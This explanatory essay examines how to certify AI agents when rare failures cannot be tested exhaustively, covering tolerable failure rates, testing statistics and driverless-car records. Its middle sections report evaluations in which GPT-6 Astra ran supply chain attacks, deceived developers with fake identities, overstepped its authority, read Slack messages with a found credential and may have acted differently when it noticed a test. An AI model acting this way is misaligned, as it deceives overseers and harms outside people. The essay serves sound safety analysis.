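# Certifying AI systems for deployment when rare failures cannot be exhaustively tested

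## What certification means when testing cannot settle the question

Certification is a formal decision, by someone entitled to make it, that a named system meets a stated standard for a stated use. It is routine in many industries. The think tank Third Way notes in *Check Before Launch* that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, but vetting of the most powerful AI models is still voluntary.

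An AI system can pass every test and still have serious failures that were too rare to show up, which makes it harder to decide whether to approve it. Someone must still make that decision. Suppose a language model that can browse the web, run code and send messages on its user's behalf does serious harm in one task out of every million. If evaluators tried it on ten thousand tasks much like the real ones, there is a 99 percent chance that they saw no harm. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, they can expect about ten such harms daily. A rare failure here means a harmful failure whose rate is too low for feasible testing to measure, but which may still occur at the scale of use. Refusing approval also does harm, because it denies the system's benefits to everyone it would have helped.

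### What a certificate adds to a test result

Certification is part of what standards bodies call conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets its requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual sequence: examining the thing against its requirements, deciding from the evidence whether it meets them, issuing a statement that it does, and surveillance, which means checking repeatedly that the statement still holds. A set of NIST slides phrases these stages as questions. The one for surveillance, "What about assurances next week?", is hard to answer for software that its developer keeps updating.

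Testing belongs only to the examining stage. Carnahan and Phelps say that it yields information on which someone can base a statement, but does not include the statement itself. Passing every test is therefore not yet a finding that the system is fit for use. Someone has to infer fitness from the test results, and when failures are rare, that inference is a large one. Carnahan and Phelps also warn that a standard can leave out what matters. One that covers a coffee pot's cord but ignores its heating element gives no confidence in the pot's electrical safety. Similarly, a certificate that an AI system answers questions accurately gives little assurance to someone who worries that it will delete their files.

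### Certification and its neighbours

One example of AI certification is the assessment that the British Standards Institution (BSI), a standards and assessment body, launched in October 2026 for biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. BSI examines the technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data, and a positive result leads to a certificate, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. People often use "certification" interchangeably with the names of several related activities.

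Verification means confirming, on objective evidence, that a claim is true. For example, an outside engineer might verify a developer's claim that its model refused all of 5,000 test requests for malware by checking the logs. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, applies the term to events that have already occurred or results already obtained. For claims about an intended future use, which is nearly all that a decision to deploy concerns, it uses the term "validation" and a weaker standard, "plausibility".

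An auditor gathers information and judges how far something meets requirements set in advance. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House commitment that centres on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An auditor under such an arrangement may report serious weaknesses and still have no say over whether the system is deployed.

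A licence is legal permission to do something that would be illegal without it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three US bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A legislature can make a certificate the condition of a licence, but certification and licensing can also be separate. The FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would have the government license the independent organisations that verify models, according to her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary review and expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

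In an attestation, a named person, the signatory, signs a statement vouching for a claim and the evidence behind it, and answers for that statement afterwards. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI executives sign quarterly safety and compliance statements under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework, which is not yet a bill, uses the term "certifications" for these statements, but they would be attestations, because the executive vouches for the company's conduct and the signature does not by itself approve any particular system. The threat of a perjury charge matters a good deal because, under the ISO/IEC definition reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity does not of itself provide any contractual or other legal guarantee.

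Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards, and accepting it is a separate decision from certifying the system. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe "risk owners", the people in critical industries who must understand the hazards and make sure someone deals with them. For example, a hospital may use a certified note-taking system that will very occasionally write down the wrong dose. The certifier has found that the system meets its standard, but the hospital's medical director still has to decide whether patients should bear the chance of harm that remains with nurses checking the notes.

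### Who can certify

Under the ISO/IEC definition, which Gaia-X's *Certification* reproduces, only a third party can certify. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product issues a "declaration". This rule makes sense for products such as kettles, but for AI it would exclude most of the decisions that matter, because developers make them. A wider definition, under which a developer, an independent assessor or a public authority can certify, is therefore more useful.

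At present, the developer usually decides whether to release a system. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said that developers test, fix what they find and test again before making that decision. The developer knows the system best but also has the most to gain from approving it. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) add that a company's internal commitment can fade without outsiders seeing much of the change. They point to Meta, which disbanded its responsible-AI team, and Microsoft, which eliminated its ethics and society division. They also describe an incentive that discourages honest certificates. A firm that documents a weakness gives plaintiffs, regulators and competitors information they can use against it, while a rival that records very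 little avoids that risk.

An independent assessor has less reason to overlook problems, but not every outside assessor is independent. ISO/IEC classify a consultant who acts for the provider and under its control as part of the first party, the provider's own side. NIST observed in its slides that even a true third party has a financial interest in the assessment itself. NPR reported that, with no uniform rules, AI evaluators face a lopsided balance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. By December 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported, the White House had given frontier developers until the end of that month to hire external safety auditors, which makes the terms of hiring important. A competent assessor may also lack the authority to certify. Biometric Update explained that until BSI obtains formal designation under the EU's AI Act, its biometric scheme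 only helps providers prepare for certification.

Public authorities can have the legal power that private assessors lack, but they may lack the means to use it. Third Way considers the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, too small for systematic assessment. Representative Josh Gottheimer, on the other hand, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine a covered model before release. MeriTalk reported that the developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. A model released this way would be permitted but not certified, because no one would have made a decision about it.

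AI industry leaders now broadly accept some outside check but disagree about who should hold the authority. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 a standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back. A month earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for a federal agency modeled on the aviation regulator, with statutory power to block unsafe models. Proposals in Congress also differ on who would do the testing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verifiers. All three were still proposals in early December 2026.

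### Why rare failures escape testing

Whoever certifies will face the same gap in the evidence, and it has four causes.

One obstacle to exhaustive testing is the range of possible inputs. A system that accepts free text, files, images and the output of other software can encounter more situations than anyone could list, and small changes in an input can alter what it does. In *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, Camacho (2026) considers it infeasible to test every operating condition of a military system that uses AI. He works for a software vendor, but the point does not depend on his employment there.

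Systems may also be used in ways that differ from the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to generalize results much beyond the test's specific settings, and in 2026 several AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected. Papakonstantinou and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to facts that no test of a model alone can capture, such as who uses it, for what purpose and under whose oversight, and part to changes in usage after release.

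Some people also deliberately search for inputs that make the system fail. An input that would turn up by chance once in a hundred million conversations can cause harm every day after someone finds it and posts it online. The failure rate that testers estimated from ordinary use is then too low.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which developers and evaluators call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that more capable systems are increasingly able to do this. If a model does, its clean test record is evidence of how it behaves during tests, and perhaps of little else.

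A bigger test budget helps cover the range of inputs, but it does much less about the other three causes. A million more tests would have the same flaws as the earlier ones if they still covered the wrong kind of use, included no determined attacker, and ran on a model that recognises the test.

### Shown to be safe, or accepted with known uncertainty

Safety engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assured" when there are good reasons to believe that it will not do certain harmful things, or will do them very rarely, for instance no more than once in a million demands. For critical computer-controlled systems, the requirement is typically less than one failure in a billion. Testing alone cannot establish a failure rate that low, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, how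 the design removes or contains each one, and why they can trust that the builders carried out the design correctly.

Machine learning systems lack that second support. Training produces their behaviour experimentally, from examples, and their inner workings are too opaque for this kind of understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present and regard existing proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative.

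Approval can mean that a system has been shown to be safe, with a justified claim that its failures will stay below some bound. It can also mean that the system has been accepted with known uncertainty. This weaker kind of approval comes with an account of what the evidence supports, how much worse the truth could be, and who has agreed to go ahead anyway. Many sensible decisions are of this kind, such as approving the first flight of a new aircraft. Problems arise when the public or the signatory mistakes this kind of approval for a demonstration of safety.

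A certifier can respond to the gap in two ways, and can combine them. One is to gather evidence other than full tests. The United States does this through its stockpile stewardship programme, which certifies nuclear weapons without exploding them. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the model with simpler, conventionally engineered components that check its behaviour as it runs, so that the case for safety rests mostly on parts that people understand. They concede that some of these components are hard to build without AI of their own, such as one that guards a self-driving car and must perceive the other vehicles on the road.

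The other response is to have a responsible person sign off on the system with the uncertainty stated. The signature shows who judged the remaining doubt tolerable. It adds no new fact about the system, though signatories may look harder before signing if they will have to answer for a failure. For some systems, no signature should be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby think that tolerating some failures and recovering from them suits new technologies where learning by doing is acceptable, but they exclude cases where the harm would be irreversible.

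The certifier first writes down the claim, including its tolerable rate (the highest failure rate per unit of use that the certificate allows) and its operating envelope (the uses, users, tools and conditions for which the certificate is valid). The certifier then calculates how far test results can support that claim. Where they fall short, the certifier needs other evidence. Nuclear weapons laboratories have long experience of gathering such evidence, and the certifier must work out which of their methods apply to AI. The developer then sets out all the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use, and critics look for flaws in it. The certificate is drafted and signed only after this review. Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use, and the certifier uses the findings to decide whether to renew or withdraw the certificate.

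## Stating the claim and the tolerable failure rate

A certifiable claim names a particular system and sets a limit that the system could turn out to exceed. Nobody can certify "this AI agent is safe", because it is too vague for any test result to contradict. A certifiable claim has seven parts: the exact system with its safeguards, the operating envelope, the definition of a failure, the unit of exposure for counting failures (tasks, hours or miles), the tolerable rate, the confidence required and the period of validity.

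The acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to should be set before testing begins. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set both. Statistical tools for certifying neural networks would then estimate whether the system stays under the limit. The order matters because choosing the limit is a value judgment about how much harm people should bear, rather than an engineering measurement. A developer that chose its limit after seeing the results could pick one that its system had already met. Levy and Perl point out that the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for evidence of safety, but none puts a number on acceptable risk.

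### An invented agent and its target

Suppose a company wants a certificate for an AI agent that does office work for its customers. The agent handles 10 million tasks a day, and the certifier will tolerate at most one serious unauthorised action a year. Ten million tasks a day comes to 3.65 billion a year, so the tolerable rate is one in 3.65 billion, or about 2.7 in 10 billion per task. The full claim might look like this:

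| Part of the claim | Wording for the invented agent |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1.0 of the agent, with its action filter and monitoring switched on |
| Operating envelope | Office work for business customers, using email, documents and a web browser, with no access to payments |
| Failure | An action that nobody with authority permitted and that destroys or exposes someone's data or breaks into a computer system |
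| Unit of exposure | One task, at a volume of up to 10 million tasks a day |
| Tolerable rate | 2.7 in 10 billion per task |
| Confidence | 95 percent |
| Period of validity | One year, ending early if the developer changes the model, its safeguards or its tools |

The tolerable rate is an average, so it does not cap the number of failures in any one year. If the agent failed at exactly this rate and its failures were independent, the chance of two or more in a given year would be 26 percent. To be 95 percent sure of no more than one failure in a given year, a certifier would need a stricter limit, about 1 in 10 billion per task.

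The claim also has to include a limit on the volume of use. If the company's business doubled to 20 million tasks a day, an agent that stayed within the same rate per task could cause two serious incidents a year.

### Why the certificate must name the configuration

Companies usually offer a language model with other software, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. The same model without its classifiers is a different system and may have a very different failure rate.

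The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, after switching off the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks. AISI was looking for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts that disputed accurate security reviews.

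The 29.2 percent was measured without the classifiers that OpenAI's released product has to stop this behaviour, so it is not the product's failure rate. If the classifiers stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, the rate would fall to about 0.3 percent, and if they stopped half, to about 15 percent. The experiment does not show which is closer. AISI also considered it a serious limitation that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The result does show that a certifier should not rely on the model itself to avoid this behaviour. To support a claim about the released product, testers have to keep the classifiers on and measure how often they miss attacks.

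There are good reasons to test without safeguards as well. OpenAI explained that AISI had disabled the classifiers in an earlier evaluation to measure the model's underlying capability, which matters if an attacker finds a way round them. But the result may not apply to another configuration. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026 GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Both accounts can be true, but neither gives a failure rate for the version that customers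 use.

Even a single document can report tests of different configurations of a model. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its benchmark of difficult conversations without system-level safeguards, but kept the protections for under-18s in place when it tested those protections. OpenAI also cautions that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched. A certificate that names only the model could therefore cover several systems, including some that nobody tested.

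### How a claim fails without its other parts

Without an operating envelope, nobody knows which test results apply. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sarah Gooding of the security company Socket describes a related AISI experiment in which Astra faced hard cybersecurity challenges and could apparently reach the internet. She reports that Astra targeted outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions left open whether it could use the internet. When a sentence in the instructions prohibited internet use, it did so in 2 of 500, a thirtyfold difference. A developer could reasonably certify the agent only for customers who include that sentence, but would then need a way to ensure that they do.

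How failure is defined can reverse the ranking of two models. Gooding reports that in OpenAI's own test of whether its models stayed within their authorised target, Sol strayed 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's supply chain experiment, Astra did worse than Sol. In a separate set of cyber evaluations, AISI defined cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of those tests. These results come from different tasks and can all be correct. A certifier who wrote only "the agent stays within its authority" could cite whichever result suited the decision.

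The definition must also settle borderline cases in advance. Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security notes that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning had identified the reply as probably automated. Such an action would be a failure under the invented agent's claim, because nobody with authority permitted it, but not under a looser definition such as "acts without asking".

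If a claim omits the unit of exposure, readers can misjudge the failure rate by more than tenfold. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra would read. Gooding gives the attacks' success rate as 8.5 percent "across 15 attempts per scenario". If that is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 15 attempts worked, a single attempt may succeed only about 0.6 percent of the time. If it is an average over all attempts, the rate per attempt is 8.5 percent. The unit also matters for the invented agent, since one task may involve many actions. With 50 actions per task, its limit of 2.7 in 10 billion per task becomes about 5.5 in a trillion per action.

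Exposure also matters when applying a test result to real use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its internal coding tasks in a simulation, and its reviewing system raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra, such as using a credential it had found to read Slack messages. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, which would mean roughly 6,300 flags a day at 10 million daily tasks. Many of these might not meet the invented agent's definition of a failure, and customers' tasks may differ from OpenAI's. Even so, the flag rate is more than two million times the target failure rate.

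OpenAI presented the same figures mainly as an improvement, because Sol had received 73 flags. Without a tolerable rate, a developer can only offer this kind of comparison. It shows that the new model did better than the old one in that simulation, but not whether either was good enough to release.

Observing zero failures means little without a stated confidence level. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs in which its instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data could cause. The invented agent would do that many tasks in under three minutes. Requiring 95 percent confidence means that the results must be good enough to have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring if the true failure rate were above the limit. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does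 not establish reliability across settings.

A claim with no expiry date becomes less reliable as the system and its surroundings change. Developers update models, customers connect new tools, and attackers share methods that did not exist when the system was tested. The invented agent's certificate therefore lapses after a year or at the first significant change, whichever comes sooner.

### Three ways to choose a tolerable rate

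The "one a year" in the example is a choice that a certifier needs to justify. Safety regulators have mostly relied on absolute targets, comparisons with risks people already accept, or a duty to keep reducing risk until further effort is not worthwhile.

Aviation has the best-known absolute target. Levy and Perl describe how engineers assign every function of an aircraft an acceptable failure probability based on how critical it is. For flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours of operation. Regulators originally derived this number from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of them caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs were to do no worse, which meant one in ten million hours for all systems together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic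 failures and divided the limit by a hundred, which gave one in a billion hours for each.

This reasoning depends on a long accident record and a list of the ways the machine can fail, and general-purpose models have neither. They have been widely used for only a few years, and nobody knows whether an agent that writes code and also answers patients' letters has a hundred ways of causing a catastrophe or a hundred thousand. Engineers can list an aircraft's functions because they designed them, but customers keep finding new uses for a model after its release.

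Even in aviation, a target for software failures can leave out some dangers. Levy and Perl write that no recorded commercial crash has resulted from a failure in software developed under the industry's standard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, however, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified. An AI agent could similarly do great harm while following its instructions exactly, and the invented claim would not count that as a failure if the customer had permitted the action.

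The hypothetical agent's target failure rate is of the same order of magnitude as aviation's. If each task takes six minutes, the agent works 365 million hours a year, so one failure a year is about 2.7 failures per billion hours. Some certifiers might find this target too strict, because most serious unauthorised actions would do far less damage than the loss of an airliner. A more careful claim would set separate limits for different degrees of harm, such as one a year for a data breach at a single company and a far lower rate for an attack on a hospital.

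Comparing a system with humans is easier to explain to the public. A regulator of self-driving cars can compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers, because police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades. The method works only if such records exist and people and machines do comparable work. For office agents, nobody records how often human assistants do something seriously unauthorised, and much of what an agent does would not have been done by a human at all.

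Matching humans may also be too low a standard at this scale. At 10 million tasks a day, even one serious harm per million tasks would mean about ten serious harms a day. Copies of the same agent share weaknesses to a degree that human assistants don't, so one malicious web page could cause thousands of failures in an afternoon. Comparing a new model with its predecessor has a further drawback, because a model somewhat better than an unacceptable one may still be unacceptable.

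British safety law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has also suggested limits above which it would normally consider a risk unacceptable, such as a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers. The "reasonably practicable" test suits a field where safeguards are improving, because a precaution that was impractical last year may be cheap now.

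Applying the duty, though, requires an estimate of how much harm each precaution prevents. For a model with open-ended uses, the developer may know how much computing time a new filter uses and how many customers it annoys, but have only a rough idea of the harm it prevents. Much of that harm would fall on outsiders, such as the software maintainers in AISI's simulations, and the developer has a reason to underestimate it. Without an upper limit on acceptable risk, the duty could also justify releasing a very dangerous system because making it safer would be too expensive.

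For a widely used agent, an absolute limit on yearly harm is the best starting point, because the permitted failure rate per task falls as use grows. The duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable can then reduce the risk further. Neither solves the problem of open-ended use. A certifier can reduce that problem by approving a model only for uses that someone has examined, as the invented agent's envelope does. If a developer wants approval for every use, the limit must also cover harms that nobody has yet thought of.

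### What developers state instead

Frontier developers mostly commit to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. For example, Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, this means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold doesn't specify how often Astra may do this without permission.

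*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the developers' published policies go beyond this. It scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Two researchers gave each criterion an initial score from 0 to 100 percent, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

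Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 and Cohere was last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means the industry could have corrected much of the shortfall. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerable level of risk, that company would still have scored only 39 percent.

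Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came fairly close on severity, counting harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it did not give an acceptable probability. Eight companies had vague capability thresholds that left terms such as "meaningful uplift" unexplained. The researchers also found no measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1 percent of bypass attempts succeed.

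Some commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. This provision has the same weakness as comparing a new model with its predecessor, because the standard can fall whenever one company behaves badly.

The scores should be treated with some caution. Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. Most of them work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Their criteria come from an earlier paper that one of them led, and they assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. But readers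 can easily check that the probabilities are missing from the documents, and this finding does not depend on how the criteria were weighted.

Developers can fairly reply that abilities are testable today, but a probability for an unprecedented catastrophe would be little more than a guess. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The reply is weaker for safeguards, whose failures developers already count. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the malicious instructions in one automated test, up from 96.23 percent for the earlier model. OpenAI could commit in advance to a minimum score on such a test and withhold any model that scored lower. That standard would still be far from 2.7 in 10 billion, but outsiders could check whether the company had kept to it.

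## Calculating how much testing can show

Once a claim specifies a tolerable failure rate, a certifier can calculate how many tests are needed to support it. The hypothetical office agent would have to complete about 11 billion tasks without a serious failure. The algebra is short, but it relies on assumptions that AI systems often violate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose testers give the agent n tasks and it fails none of them. Assume that every task has the same probability p of failure, that the tasks are a fair sample of what customers will ask for, and that no result influences another. A single task then passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n.

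If p were high, such a long run of passes would be very unlikely. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the invented agent, which handles 10 million tasks a day.

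| Clean tests | Upper bound per task (95 percent) | Failures the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 a day |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 30 a day |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 2 a week |
| 11 billion | 1 in 3.65 billion | 1 a year |

A million tests without a serious failure are compatible with about 11,000 serious failures a year, although the claim allows only one. Real evaluations often include far fewer tests. GPT-6 Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs by Apollo Research, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on its falsification rate. Even if those runs had been a fair sample of customers' tasks, that bound would allow 1,500 falsifications a day at the invented agent's volume.

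To show with 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than one in X, testers need about 3X tasks in a row without a failure. The agent's target is one failure in 3.65 billion tasks, so they need about 11 billion, which is as many as the entire service handles in three years. At ten cents a test, the trial would cost $1.1 billion, and the certificate would be valid for only one year. Raising the confidence to 99 percent, or allowing one failure at 95 percent, raises the number of tasks to about 17 billion.

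A trial like this would also reject many good agents. An agent that failed at exactly the tolerable rate would have a 5 percent chance of completing 11 billion tasks without a failure. One ten times safer would pass 74 percent of the time. An agent would have to be about 58 times safer than the claim requires to have a 95 percent chance of passing.

Someone also has to decide whether each task ended in a failure. People can't read 11 billion transcripts, so software would do most of the judging. If the software missed half the failures, the upper bound would double. If it wrongly flagged one harmless task in 100,000, people would have about 110,000 false alarms to review.

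### Why engineers stopped relying on tests alone

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among safety engineers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Testing a single copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

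AI agents are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and is limited more by computing budget than by time. Butler and Finelli calculated a similar speedup for a system that receives only one input a day in service. If testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months instead of more than a million years. But Butler and Finelli also warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and this applies even more to an agent that may have rewritten a customer's files.

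Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend had continued, the program would have needed 23 bug fixes to reach the flight computer's standard, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

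Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. While total testing time grew almost twelvefold, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, leaving rarer ones that are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers need a long run without failures after the last repair. An AI developer that retrains its model after a failure should therefore restart its count of failure-free tests.

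Littlewood and Strigini preferred to calculate the chance that a system will keep working, rather than an upper bound on its failure rate. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the system, their formula is:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of hours the system has run without failing. After one year without failure, the invented agent would have a 50 percent chance of another. After three such years, the chance of a fourth would be 75 percent, and it would take 19 to reach 95 percent. Requiring 19 years without failure is much stricter than requiring the three-year trial, which tests only the average failure rate.

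Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method under which someone who is already 95 percent confident that a system has no relevant faults can, after n hours without failure, expect about 10n more. Aviation engineers gain that confidence by examining the design, which is not yet possible for a large language model. A developer's good record is a weak substitute. By another formula in Littlewood and Strigini, ten successes in ten earlier products would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next one falls short, even if all the products were equally hard to get right.

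### Multiplying the safeguards

A developer might try to avoid the 11 billion tests by measuring each safeguard separately. Suppose the model attempts a serious unauthorised action once in 100,000 tasks, and its action filter misses one such attempt in 40,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 4 billion tasks, which meets the target. Testers could support the first rate with about 300,000 tasks in which the model makes no such attempt, and the second with about 120,000 harmful actions, all blocked.

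The multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. If the actions that the model misclassifies as acceptable also tend to be hard for the filter to detect, the filter might miss one in ten of them. The agent would then fail once in a million tasks, or ten times a day.

Several teams can write separate versions of a program and have the versions vote on each output, but voting helps less when the versions make the same mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers working separately can make mistakes on the same ones. Language models trained on similar text may have more in common than those programmers did, so when one model guards another, it is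 risky to calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying their failure rates.

Testing whether safeguards fail independently is difficult because joint failures can also be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours and are assumed to fail independently. If the versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century and probably not see a joint failure. They would then overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

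### What driverless cars have shown so far

Driverless cars offer a real example of these calculations. About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a driverless car is at least this safe. Those miles must be free of deaths, according to engineering.com's account of the research, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, which gives the human rate more exactly as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate yields 275 million miles.

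In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before autonomous cars went on sale. They noted that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time, and calculated that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to reach 275 million.

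Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since driven almost that far. In September 2026, it claimed that its cars had 841 (82 percent) fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Chance could plausibly change a count of 185 by about 15 percent in either direction, far too little to explain the difference.

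Waymo's record on deaths is much less conclusive. With no deaths in 271 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average. But tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that federal records for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo. A motorcyclist hit the back of the vehicle, fell into the road and was struck by another car. Counting that death raises the upper bound to about 1.75, well above the human rate. A certifier who counted only crashes that Waymo caused might exclude this death, so whether the evidence is enough depends on how failure is defined.

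Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles in Phoenix, compared with 0.10 for human drivers. Its estimate is based on a single crash, because only one crash in the 68.6 million miles it had driven there would give a rate that rounds to 0.01. The upper bound on the true rate is about 0.07, so the true reduction could be 90 percent or only 30 percent.

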